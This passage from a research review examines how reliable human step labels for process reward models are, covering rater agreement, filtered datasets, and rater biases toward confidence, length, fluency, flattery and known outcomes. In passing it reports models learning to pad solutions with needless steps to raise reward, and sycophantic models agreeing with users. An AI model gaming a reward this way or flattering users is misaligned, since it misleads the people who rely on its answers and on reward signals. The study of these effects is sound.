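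The same problem arises with agents, which are models that act through tools such as search engines. *ToolComp* (Nath, Raja and colleagues, 2025) counts a step as correct if it is "a reasonable action towards achieving the final answer". Raters rewrite any step they mark as incorrect, and the model continues from the corrected version. Later steps therefore don't inherit the mistake, which avoids the problem with the last step in the spider answer. The method produced 1,731 step labels on 485 tasks. But a corrected run is partly the rater's work, so the labels show little about how people judge a run in which the model makes a mistake and still reaches the right answer. Nath and colleagues also redid any samples with ambiguous prompts or wrong labels, then reviewed the whole set again with three trusted raters. This probably improved the labels, but it means they reflect a negotiated standard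 rather than independent judgments.

In *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), raters labelled 8,509 steps in 1,000 unaltered agent runs as correct, neutral or incorrect. The neutral label covers reasonable exploration, such as opening a valid web address that turns out to be dead. Once an agent makes a mistake, every step that depends on it also counts as incorrect, until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to something unrelated. Two raters labelled each run and agreed on 89.1% of the steps, with a kappa of 0.767.

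This agreement is high for such open-ended work, but the raters had a lot of help. After pilot studies showed that complex tasks reduced agreement, Fan and colleagues gave the raters official solutions, along with step labels from three language models. The final human labels matched each model's labels only 67% to 72% of the time, which the researchers take as a sign of independent judgement. The raters did often overrule the models, but two raters could still agree on a difficult step because both had followed the same suggestion. The rule about dependent steps also raises agreement, as it does in *Hard2Verify*.

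In successful runs, between 3.8% and 14.0% of the agents' steps were incorrect, depending on the set of tasks. Outcome supervision would reward those steps along with the correct ones. The kappa of 0.767 covers successful and failed runs together, so it doesn't show how well raters find mistakes in successful runs.

Two datasets can also label the same step differently even when all the raters do their job well. A true but useless remark doesn't count against an answer in REVEAL, and Fan and colleagues label it neutral. In *PSPO*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) had people label steps in quantitative questions, some based on news and forum posts. They treated a correct but unhelpful step as neutral, but a step irrelevant to the question as negative. A PRM trained on one of these datasets would look unreliable on another only because the conventions differ.

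Kim, Lee and Kim (2026), in *PRO-Step*, use a stricter convention. They study models that answer questions by searching for documents, and their instructions make "bad" the default label for any step that contributes nothing new. They report how well two labellers agreed on 500 steps:

| Kind of step | Steps | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving the answer | 200 | 91% | 0.82 |
| Searching | 249 | 77% | 0.52 |
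| Reasoning only | 50 | 56% | 0.12 |

The two labellers in the table agreed about answers and hardly at all about reasoning, but both were language models: QwQ-32B, which labelled the training data, and Claude Opus 4.7, which labelled the sample again. The only human check was an audit in which the research team labelled 50 runs and matched QwQ-32B on 84% of the steps. That figure measures people's agreement with a model, not with one another, and it combines reasoning with searching.

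The kappa of 0.12 still gives reason to doubt the criterion. Chance agreement on the reasoning steps was about 50%, and the two models agreed only slightly more often than that. The estimate is very rough because it rests on only 50 steps, and the true kappa could plausibly be anywhere from below zero to about 0.4. Kim and colleagues attribute the low agreement to the subjectivity of deciding whether a passage of thought adds useful information. They add that reasoning-only steps are rare, making up only 0.5% of the steps in their training data. That limits the harm to their own PRM, but the low agreement is still a problem for anyone who wants to reward reasoning in particular.

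*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) compares an automatic verifier with human labels in three settings and reports consistently lower agreement on the process than on the outcome. The paper also attributes this gap to subjectivity. A weak verifier could produce the same gap, so the result is only indirect evidence about human raters.

### High and low agreement in law

Studies of legal reasoning have reported kappas from near zero to above 0.8, and most of the spread seems to come from differences in the raters' tasks. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three raters checked whether models had carried out the reasoning steps expected in European human-rights cases. They agreed on 97% of the verdicts, but the kappa was only 0.14, which the paper attributes to almost every step being present.

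Hardly any steps were missing, so there is little evidence that the raters would notice a missing one. They also scored how thoroughly the models had performed each step, from 1 to 5. Their scores were within a point of one another 87% of the time, which is easy when most of the scores are close together, but alpha was 0.09.

The highest agreement figure for legal reasoning, an alpha of 0.832, is in *Benchmarking Multi-Step Legal Reasoning and Analyzing Chain-of-Thought Effects in Large Language Models* (2025). Trained law students recorded the steps of reasoning in official court decisions, and it is easier to agree on what a court argued than on whether a model argued well. *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning* (2025) covers model reasoning and reports an average kappa of 0.819 between student raters, but on only ten traces. *LegalReasoner* (2025) uses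 automatic labels, checked against 160 hand-labelled steps.

Some papers use a more lenient measure of agreement. In *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026), three raters compared whole traces, with 96% "majority agreement" and an alpha of 0.615. Majority agreement means only that at least two of the three raters chose the same label, which would happen 78% of the time if they picked at random among three labels.

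### How discarding items raises agreement

Published agreement can also be high because researchers have removed disputed items, as they did for *ProcessBench*. *LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,595 solutions to problems in four sciences and five kinds of logical reasoning. Three raters looked for the first wrong step in each solution, named the type of error and explained it. If they disagreed, each rater saw the others' labels and reasons, and could accept them or argue back. If they still disagreed, they read the replies and decided again whether to change their labels.

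The researchers then discarded any solution on which all three raters still differed, and any that had a wrong final answer but no error the raters could find. Together these made up about 15% of the total. All three raters agreed on between 72% and 92% of the remaining solutions, depending on the subject.

Discussion can improve labels, because a rater who missed an error may recognise it once a colleague points it out. But a rater can also give in to a confident colleague who is wrong. Either way, the final labels are no longer independent, so their agreement doesn't measure how reliably a rater would judge the solution alone.

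An invented example shows how much discarding can change the figures. Four pairs of raters label 50 steps each. In three of the pairs, both raters accept 32 steps, both flag 8 and they disagree on 10. In the fourth, both accept 24, both flag 6 and they disagree on 20. The researchers first drop the fourth pair and its steps because it agreed least. They then discard 20 of the remaining 30 disputed steps as too ambiguous to label. Within each pair, each rater flagged half of the disputed steps.

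| Steps counted | Both accept | Both flag | Split | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 120 | 30 | 50 | 75% | 0.37 |
| Without the weakest pair | 96 | 24 | 30 | 80% | 0.48 |
| Also without 20 disputed steps | 96 | 24 | 10 | 92% | 0.78 |

The kappa more than doubles although nobody has changed a verdict. Dropping weak raters can help if the remaining raters label more steps, but the researchers should then measure agreement again on new steps. A pair of raters can also look weak because they happened to get the hardest steps. Discarding disputed steps doesn't make raters better at judging such steps, and it can't remove errors that both raters missed.

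A PRM in use has to score whatever a model writes, including ambiguous steps like the ones that were discarded. A test set without such steps will make the PRM look better than it is. In *BioPRM*, Shao, Ling and colleagues (2026) trained a PRM on laboratory protocols. Two reviewers with biological expertise independently checked the protocols that the team had collected itself. The paper reports that the reviewers agreed but gives no figure. The team also removed 591 records with unresolved review findings and filtered the test set as well as the training data.

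Selection can also happen before the main labelling begins. In *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026), three raters judged whether an agent's actions served the user's task and reached a kappa of 0.84. One experienced rater had already removed uninformative actions, such as waiting or clicking on an empty part of the screen. Such actions are hard to judge, so removing them probably raised agreement.

For the medical dataset *MedPRMBench*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models plant errors in sound reasoning, and 86 physicians then checked the results. In one trace, the model invents a blood-test result, relies on it in later steps and still reaches the correct diagnosis. On 5,763 steps that two physicians labelled separately, the labels agreed 84.7% of the time (kappa 0.69). All of these steps came from traces with planted errors, and across the dataset about a third of the steps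 in such traces were wrong. Real mistakes in a mostly sound trace would be rarer and perhaps less obvious.

The researchers also accepted a physician's correction only if at least two of three language models supported it, which excluded 1,600 candidates. That rule could remove exactly the errors that only physicians detect. Still, training a PRM on the reviewed labels raised the share of errors it detected by 6.55 percentage points and lowered its false-alarm rate on sound traces from 5.6% to 2.1%, compared with training without the review.

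Researchers can also choose samples that make agreement harder. For *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), two graduate students in clinical medicine sorted 500 traces into three kinds of failure. The researchers oversampled borderline cases, but the students still reached a kappa of 0.61. They would probably have agreed more often on an ordinary sample. Their kappa can't be ranked against the physicians' 0.69 because the tasks were different.

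## Length, fluency, confidence and flattery

Agreement between raters can't reveal a bias they all share, such as trust in a confident tone. To detect such a bias, researchers have to vary the irrelevant feature, keep the substance the same and see whether the ratings change.

Raters are sometimes right to prefer answers with these features. A longer answer may contain more useful detail, and a confident writer may know more. The preference is an error when the rater was asked to judge something else, such as whether the facts are right, or when the feature appears without the quality it usually signals.

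Nearly all the experiments concern whole answers. Some used models from 2023 that are now outdated, though human raters have presumably changed less than the models have.

### Confidence

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, varied how confident answers sounded by giving five language models hidden instructions. One instruction asked for a cautious, uncertain answer, "as if you are unfamiliar with the topic", and another for an authoritative and persuasive one. A third asked for simple words, and a fourth for complex, technical language. The models summarised news articles, described products and answered how-to questions.

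One group of crowd workers scored the overall quality of the answers from 1 to 5. A second group marked seven kinds of error as present or absent, and a third rated how assertive and how complex each answer was. Changing a model's tone can also change how often it is wrong, so the researchers checked 300 of the 1,500 answers themselves. The table gives the share of answers with a factual error, excluding refusals.

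| Hidden instruction | Crowd raters | Researchers | Crowd rate as a share of researchers' rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| Authoritative and assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |
| Simple words | 5.1% | 25.0% | 20% |
| Complex and technical | 4.4% | 18.6% | 24% |

Crowd raters found fewer errors in the assertive answers than in the cautious ones, although the researchers found about twice as many. Raters also flagged fewer of the assertive answers for misrepresenting the request (2.6%, compared with 8.5% of the cautious ones), while the researchers flagged more (19.3%, compared with 14.6%).

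The more confident answers were less accurate here, although confidence is often a fair sign of knowledge. This was partly because the cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. The raters had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, which is a better method than judging by confidence. But they earned £0.60 per pair of answers and median pay was over £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes, which leaves little time to look anything up.

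The size of the gap is uncertain. Hosking and colleagues based the researchers' rates on about 60 answers per instruction, and they concede that their own ratings are not strictly unbiased. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, four raters judged each answer and the most common verdict counted. If the same rule applied here, an error that only one of the four raters noticed would not appear in the crowd's figures. But these problems don't easily explain why the crowd's rate fell while the researchers' rate rose.

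Overall quality also correlated with assertiveness (0.68) and complexity (0.53). These correlations are weaker evidence of bias than the error counts. Hosking and colleagues point out that good answers may simply strike people as more assertive. The rating form also asked how "assertive and persuasive" each answer was, and a good answer ought to be persuasive.

In the earlier experiment, raters saw some answers that the same model had written for a different request. These answers deserved low marks for relevance but were no more likely to be false, and the instructions were to judge facts "regardless of what the request said". Raters did mark them down for relevance, and correctly reported no more repetition or refusal than usual. But they also flagged more factual errors and self-contradictions. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people quickly form an opinion of the whole answer and let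 it influence their ratings of each quality.

This matters for process supervision, where raters are supposed to label each step independently of what they think of the rest. A separate problem is that overall scores gave factual errors little weight. Refusing a reasonable request lowered an answer's score far more than getting a fact wrong did.

### Length

A preference for longer answers is harder to classify, because longer answers are often better. *PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) collected 90,000 human ratings of answers in ten Indian languages. When two answers differed by 40 to 100 words, a language model acting as judge picked the longer one about 60% of the time, and human raters picked it slightly more often. The preference weakened when the difference exceeded 100 words, and Watts and colleagues suspect this is because very long answers in these languages often contained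 gibberish. They did not control the lengths of the answers, so the longer ones may have been better.

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, controlled the length of the answers. They had GPT-4 write twelve versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions, then edited them by hand. Some versions had about 100 words and others about 50, and some contained planted mistakes. One flawed answer on coping with stress recommends ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", which combines flute-playing and yoga. Crowd workers compared the versions in pairs, and 20 better-educated raters, whom Wu and Aji call experts, judged 200 of the 5,280 pairs.

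The scores below use the Elo system from chess, which converts wins, losses and ties into ratings. A 100-point lead means an expected result of 64%, counting a tie as half a win.

| Version of the answer | Crowd | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| Correct, 50 words | 970 | 1029 |
| Several minor factual errors, 100 words | 1032 | 1024 |
| Several major factual errors, 100 words | 1025 | 892 |
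| Correct but ungrammatical, 100 words | 1015 | 1108 |

The long correct answer's higher score than the short correct one does not by itself show a bias towards length, since 100 correct words can give a reader more information than 50. Stronger evidence is that, by these scores, crowd workers would favour a long answer with major errors over a short correct one about 58% of the time. Experts would favour the short correct answer about 69% of the time, although each version appeared in as few as 28 of their comparisons.

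Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) ran the cleanest test of length in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*. They padded ten peer reviews from a machine-learning conference from an average of 268 words to 755 by repeating the summary in other boxes of the review form, copying in the paper's abstract and writing out the multiple-choice answers as sentences. They then randomly assigned 458 of the conference's reviewers and senior reviewers to read either the original or the padded version of a review, along with the paper.

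The padded reviews scored 4.29 on a seven-point scale and the originals 3.73. If one reader scores the padded version and another scores the original, the padded version gets the higher score 64% of the time, with ties split evenly. The padding added no detail that could justify the higher scores, and it made the reviews take longer to read.

Readers also scored four criteria on a five-point scale. The padding raised the score for coverage by 0.83 points, constructiveness by 0.37, substantiation by 0.31 and understanding by 0.25. For substantiation, readers judged whether the review's evaluations were "well supported", which is close to what a rater of reasoning has to decide. The padding raised this score less than it raised coverage, but 487 words of repetition should not have raised it at all.

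It was understandable for these readers to use length as a cue. *On the peer review reports* (2023) compares the length of referees' reports with later citations and finds that papers with longer reports tend to gain more of them. The paper takes this as evidence that detailed reviewing improves papers, though promising papers may also attract more detailed reviews. Either way, length usually accompanies effort, but it becomes an unreliable cue when a writer, or a model in training, can produce length without the effort.

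### Fluency

Psychologists call the ease with which a person takes in information "processing fluency". *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (Elangovan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reviews research, including Reber and Schwarz (1999), in which people were more likely to judge a statement true when it was easy to process. Repetition, familiarity and a statement's appearance can all make it easier to process. Elangovan and colleagues connect this to the halo effect, in which a general impression shifts judgements of particular qualities. They argue that people can therefore mistake a well-written answer for a correct one. Nine of the 19 medical-journal papers they sampled had used impression-based rating scales to measure whether a model's output was factually correct or complete.

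The ungrammatical answers from Wu and Aji are a more direct test. GPT-4 wrote them without factual errors but in the style of an intermediate learner of English. Crowd workers scored them at 1015, slightly below the fluent answers with major factual errors. Bad grammar can reasonably lower an overall rating, but hardly by as much as a major error such as recommending ten cups of coffee a day. The experts scored the ungrammatical answers much higher than those with major errors, at 1108 against 892.

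Wu and Aji also asked for separate ratings of accuracy, which grammar should not affect. Ungrammatical answers still trailed fluent correct ones by 41 points among crowd workers and 104 among experts. Some of this gap may come from differences in content, because GPT-4 wrote each version separately.

Raters in the experiment by Hosking and colleagues flagged slightly more factual errors in answers written in simple words than in technical ones, 5.1% against 4.4%, and gave the technical answers good marks for quality. The idea that easier text seems truer does not fully explain this, since it predicts that raters would trust the simple answers most. Polished technical prose takes more effort to read, but it can also sound expert. The evidence that raters penalize clumsy writing is stronger than the evidence that they generally reward simplicity.

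### Flattery and agreement

Sycophancy is a model's habit of agreeing with or flattering the person it addresses. Whether raters reward it depends partly on which kinds of agreement count as sycophancy, because agreeing with someone who is right is not a fault.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for a preference for flattery in data that Anthropic had collected to train its models. They took 15,000 pairs of answers for which a crowd worker had chosen the better one, and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more assertive. They then used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature affected the choice when the others were held constant. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, and truthfulness also made an answer more likely to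 be chosen. The effects were modest, with no single feature changing an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

In a second test, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and showed crowd workers two replies to a person who believed one of them. One reply explained the mistake. The other agreed with the person, and the researchers had picked it as the most persuasive of 4,096 attempts. The workers usually preferred the truthful reply, but less often for the harder misconceptions.

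These workers did not necessarily hold the misconception, and they had no internet access. When they chose the false reply, it was more likely because they couldn't tell it was false than because it flattered them. Data can therefore reward agreement even if no rater enjoys being agreed with, and raters who could check the facts might choose differently.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated warranted from unwarranted agreement. They used a language model to judge whether the user's claim was valid and how far each answer endorsed it. On 299 test items, the model's verdicts matched the majority verdict of three researchers 92% of the time. They applied it to the Anthropic data (HH-RLHF) and two other collections of human choices. Each figure in the table is the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more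 agreeable, minus the percentage in which it was less agreeable.

| Type of claim by the user | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claim | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claim | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claim | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement in HH-RLHF appears where the user was right, which weakens the case that its raters were rewarding flattery. The largest figure in the table is for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers to their own questions. Community Alignment recruited people in five countries to study differences in values, and its raters showed hardly any preference either way. Bhattacharjee and colleagues think the instructions and the rater's role explain part of the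 contrast. The questions, models and people also differed, so we can't tell from this comparison which of these differences mattered.

People do seem to like flattery when they are the ones receiving it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, ran two experiments with 1,604 participants. In the first, participants imagined being someone whom online commenters had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute, then read AI advice that sided either with them or with the commenters. In the second, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model that the researchers had made either flattering or not.

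Participants rated the flattering advice about 9% higher in quality in both experiments. Afterwards, they were also more certain that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. The review *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in a larger version of the study, published in *Science* in 2026 with three experiments and 2,405 participants.

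Whether the 9% is an error is debatable. Online commenters are not an authority on who is in the wrong, and in the second experiment nobody had established who was, so siding with the participant may sometimes have been fair. Some people also want comfort from such a conversation and can sensibly rate it higher when they get it. But a developer would still be wrong to treat the rating as a measure of sound advice. The effect was about as large for imagined disputes as for real ones, which matters because paid raters often have to imagine themselves as the user.

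Goldberg and colleagues' peer-review study also compared how a paper's authors rated favourable and unfavourable reviews of it. The study matched 418 pairs of reviews that were similar in length and that non-authors had scored within a point of each other. Authors scored the favourable review 1.41 points higher on the seven-point scale. They also rated its evaluations as better supported, a criterion closer to reasoning, by 1.28 points on a five-point scale, about four times the effect of padding.

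Authors know their papers better than anyone and may be right that a critic has misunderstood, but this would explain a gap this large only if favourable reviews were far better argued in ways that other readers had missed. Few paid raters have as much at stake as an author whose paper faces rejection, so the result is more relevant to ratings from ordinary users, who often judge criticism of their own code, essays or plans.

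### Expectations

Raters can also form an opinion before the model has written anything. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), 162 people each used one of six models to create an image, write a job-related message and invent funny acronyms. Beforehand, each saw a page describing either that model or a stronger or weaker one from the same family.

People who expected a stronger model than they got rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 before using it, while those who expected a weaker one gave 4.79. The gap narrowed over the three tasks but did not close. The model's real capability had a detectable effect on the quality of what people produced with it, as scored by GPT-5, but how the model was described did not.

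It is rational to expect more from a model with a better reputation, and these people had no reason to doubt the information on the page. But this is a problem for whoever collects the ratings, because a reputation based on earlier ratings then influences the new ones, so the earlier ratings count twice.

Morabito and colleagues conclude that users are "still rating the pitch, not the product" after they have used a model. Their main evidence is that changes in people's impressions tracked whether the model had met their expectations, not the quality of the work. The missing link with quality is weaker evidence than it looks, because GPT-5's quality scores correlated at only about 0.3 with human scores, and a measure that noisy can hide a real relationship. Participants also rated a model they had worked with, which is different from comparing two unlabelled answers.

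### Instructions, blinding and correction

One could reply that these are failures of study design. Better instructions would tell raters what to ignore, blinding would hide what they shouldn't know, and statistical adjustment could remove any remaining bias.

Instructions have some effect. Hosking and colleagues found that raters' overall scores tracked specific errors more closely when the raters had first checked the answer for those errors. But the raters who let irrelevance affect their factual verdicts had already been asked to judge each criterion separately. Length similarly affected the accuracy ratings in Wu and Aji's study. The table converts their Elo scores into how often a long correct answer should beat a short correct one.

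| Question to the rater | Crowd | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Which answer is better overall? | 67% | 68% |
| Which answer is more accurate? | 63% | 69% |

Neither answer contained a factual error, so a rater who followed the second question should mostly have called a tie. Narrowing the question barely reduced raters' preference for longer answers. However, the raters were given brief instructions and worked quickly. Hosking and colleagues expect more precise guidance, several examples and a trained group of raters to help, but none of these experiments tested that combination.

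Blinding works well against bias from information outside the text. Hiding the model's name removes most of the effect of its reputation, unless raters can recognise the model by its style. Showing the answers in random order stops a preference for the first or second position from favouring one model. In *PARIKSHA*, where raters didn't see model names, more than 90% of repeated comparisons had the same winner when the order of the two answers was swapped.

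Length and tone can't be hidden in the same way, because they are part of what the rater has to read. If a developer had a model rewrite every answer in one neutral style first, the rewrite could change what an answer asserts, for example by removing a "probably" that is part of the claim. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) in which language models shifted the meaning of essays when asked only to correct the grammar.

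A statistical correction for length has to separate the credit longer answers deserve for being better from the credit raters give for length alone. Suppose each extra 100 words improves an answer by 0.2 points and raters add another 0.1 points merely for length. Ratings then rise by 0.3 points per 100 words. A correction that removes the whole relationship between ratings and length also removes the 0.2 points that longer answers deserved.

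An experiment that adds padding can measure how much length raises scores without improving quality. In the peer-review trial, 487 extra words raised scores by 0.56 points, or about 0.11 points per 100 words. That figure applies only to similar readers and padding. The effect was 0.39 points among senior reviewers and 0.58 among ordinary reviewers, though the senior group was small.

Even a perfect correction of this kind only fixes averages. In the confidence experiment, crowd raters flagged about 2 in every 100 assertive answers as wrong, while the researchers' checks imply that about 25 were. A developer could learn from a correction that the labels miss about 23 errors, but not which answers contain them. Adding more raters doesn't help if they all trust the same tone. Training on individual answers requires knowing which ones are wrong, so somebody has to check them.

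### The same biases in step labels

Elangovan and colleagues recommend splitting a text into single facts and checking each one, so that a smooth overall impression has less influence. Step labelling does something similar by having people check each step of an argument. Style may therefore matter less in step labels than in ratings of whole answers, but there is little direct evidence. PRM800K, *ProcessBench* and REVEAL all measured how people label steps, but none compared different wordings of the same step. The experiment in which wordier steps scored higher tested a process reward model rather than human raters, and the model's preference could have come from the labels or from the training.

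The closest human evidence comes from ratings of single criteria. How confident an answer sounded had a large effect on whether raters said it contained a factual error, a yes-or-no verdict much like a step label. Padding a review had a smaller effect on ratings of whether its evaluations were well supported, which is much like asking whether a step follows. In both cases raters judged a whole text at once, whereas a rater checking one line of algebra can redo it and get the same result however confident the line sounds.

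Confident wording probably misleads raters most in steps that they can't check with a quick calculation, such as "it clearly follows that the remaining cases are identical". The *Hard2Verify* raters could spend hours on a solution with such claims, but a rater with three minutes would have little to judge by except how sure the sentence sounds. Clear wording, however, can legitimately earn a step a better label, since the PRM800K instructions required a step's calculations to be easy to verify.

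Length can distort the reward even when every label is right, as it did when the models in *ScalePRM* learned to add needless sub-steps. A solution with four sound steps that each score 0.97 and one wrong step that scores 0.20 has an average of 0.82. If the model adds five true but pointless steps at 0.97, the average rises to 0.89, even though the wrong step is still there. The minimum score stays at 0.20 and the product of the scores falls slightly, so the problem depends on how the developer combines the scores.

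Flattery seems less of a threat in mathematics, where a step rarely involves taking anyone's side. It could matter more in traces about moral, political or personal questions, where a step may involve granting the user's point. Raters who don't know which model wrote a trace can't be influenced by the model's reputation, but they often know whether the final answer is right, which could affect them more.

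## What happens when the rater knows the answer

The raters who labelled PRM800K saw the correct answer printed after each problem. Whether a step follows from earlier ones doesn't depend on the solution's final answer, so an ideal rater would give it the same label with or without the correct answer. Psychologists have studied how far people fall short of this ideal when they judge decisions whose good or bad outcomes they know, and arguments whose conclusions they already believe or reject.

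### Good decisions with bad results

Outcome bias means judging a decision by how it turned out instead of by the reasons for it. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate 15 medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man has had to stop working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. The operation succeeds in one version of the case, and the man dies in the other.

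The students were told to rate the quality of the thinking, which was the same in both versions. They gave the physician an average of 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Across seven such pairs of cases, the average gap was 0.70 points. Each student rated both versions, and many said they remembered their first rating and repeated it, so the gap could be larger for people who see only one version.

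Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no and one was unsure. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcomes, but all four had rated the successes higher.

A bad outcome can be fair evidence of a bad decision if the person judging it knows less than the person who made it. For example, a patient's death might suggest that the physician missed a warning sign. To rule this out, Baron and Hershey also used gambles on a fair roulette wheel, where the outcome is no evidence of how well the gambler reasoned. On a scale from −30 to 30, raters gave a man who turned down a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300 an average of 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost.

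In another experiment, the instructions stated that the physician knew no more than the reader and did not perform the operation. Baron and Hershey used only the ratings of people who said that outcomes should not count. On the four pairs of cases repeated from an earlier experiment, the average gap was 2.8 points on the same −30 to 30 scale, compared with 6.0 before. The comparison is rough because different people took part, but it suggests that clear instructions can reduce the bias without removing it.

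In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the heart case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a survey of more than 2,000 people, also included the heart case.

| Study | Who decided | Operation succeeded | Operation failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988, 20 students | Physician | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.90 |
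| 1988, 20 students | Patient | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 2023, 692 people | Physician | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.36 |
| 2023, 692 people | Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 2025, over 2,000 people | Physician | 1.66 | 0.88 | 0.78 |

The gaps in the 2023 study are large, at 1.10 standard deviations of individual ratings for physicians and 0.77 for patients. The 2025 questionnaire seems to have given the failed operation a 2% risk and the successful one an 8% risk. If so, people rated the safer decision lower.

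Most people in the 2023 study thought that outcomes should count, unlike the students in 1988. Only 44 leaned toward thinking they shouldn't, and their ratings still differed by 0.75 points depending on the outcome. So part of the overall gap comes from people applying a standard they endorse, which an instruction could correct, and part comes from people failing to follow their own standard.

Aiyer and colleagues point out that neither their study nor the original had a version with no outcome. The gap could arise because raters judge a decision more favorably after a success, more harshly after a failure, or both. In step labeling, the first effect would make raters miss errors in traces that reach the right answer, and the second would make them mark good steps as errors when the answer is wrong.

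Outcome bias doesn't appear in every study. *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* tested whether chance outcomes affect how ethical a decision seems, and its main analysis did not confirm the original result.

### Bad arguments for true conclusions

Medical decisions involve luck, but a step in a proof either follows or doesn't. Research on belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable, is therefore closer to what raters do. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, used syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion. One pair of premises was:

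- No addictive things are inexpensive.
- Some cigarettes are inexpensive.

The conclusion that some addictive things are not cigarettes is true in real life, but it doesn't follow from the premises. In a world where the only addictive things are expensive cigarettes, and cheap cigarettes exist but are not addictive, both premises hold and yet every addictive thing is a cigarette. The premises do imply that some cigarettes are not addictive, because the cheap ones can't be, but hardly anyone believes this.

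Evans and colleagues put arguments like these into short passages about current affairs. They told students to assume that everything in the passage was true and asked whether the conclusion necessarily followed. The table shows the percentage who said yes in each of three experiments.

| Argument | 24 students | 64 students | 32 students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable conclusion | 92% | 86% | 91% |
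| Valid, unbelievable conclusion | 46% | 62% | 53% |
| Invalid, believable conclusion | 92% | 66% | 67% |
| Invalid, unbelievable conclusion | 8% | 13% | 6% |

The third row resembles a trace error because the argument is bad and the reader knows the conclusion is true. In the first experiment, students accepted these arguments as often as valid ones. In the later experiments, students did better but still accepted about two-thirds of them, even when the instructions stressed saying yes only if the conclusion followed from the passage.

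Having to explain a verdict didn't help much either. In the second experiment, students who reasoned aloud accepted 75% of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions, and students who only answered accepted 63%. With 16 students in each group, the difference could easily be due to chance. Evans and colleagues think some students were rationalising verdicts they had already reached. Written reasons, like those the REVEAL raters gave for every label, let other people check a label, but they may not stop the rater's beliefs from influencing it.

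The students had no experience with such problems, and a mathematician labelling routine algebra would surely do better. The results are more relevant to steps a rater doesn't know how to check.

### Poor reasoning or a lower threshold

Students in all three experiments separated valid from invalid arguments better when the conclusion was unbelievable. Evans and colleagues suggested that people may uncritically accept a conclusion they agree with and check the logic only when they disagree. If so, believing a conclusion makes people reason worse. A rival explanation is that people notice an argument's weakness equally well in both cases but need less persuading to say "valid" when they believe the conclusion.

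The second account relies on signal detection theory, a model of decisions made on uncertain evidence. Each argument gives an impression of strength, and the person says "valid" if the impression is above a threshold. If impressions vary around an average m with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is t, the chance of acceptance is

P(accept) = Φ(m − t)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Suppose that m is 0 for invalid arguments and 1 for valid ones. With a low threshold of −0.5 for believable conclusions, people accept 93% of valid arguments and 69% of invalid ones. With a threshold of 1 for unbelievable conclusions, they accept 50% and 16%. The difference between valid and invalid grows from 24 points to 34, although the ability to tell them apart hasn't changed. These invented figures are fairly close to the results of the third experiment,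 so the acceptance rates alone can't easily settle the question.

*Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) reanalysed 22 studies in which 993 participants also rated their confidence. Overall, believable conclusions did not make people worse at telling valid from invalid arguments, which supports the threshold account. *Belief bias is response bias* (Stephens, Dunn and Hayes, 2019) also supports this account, using a different signal detection model.

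There are exceptions that may matter for expert raters. *The neural correlates of belief bias* describes work from 2013 in which belief also affected accuracy among people of higher cognitive ability, with complex syllogisms and with unlimited time. These conditions seem similar to those of a mathematician working through a long proof.

The right remedy depends on which account is correct. If believing the answer only lowers the rater's threshold for accepting a solution, a rater who passes a faulty solution may still find it less convincing than a sound one. A developer could then ask raters to compare two solutions with the same right answer, since knowing the answer helps both equally. If raters stop checking once they see the right answer, comparison won't help, and the developer has to withhold the answer.

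### Should raters see the answer?

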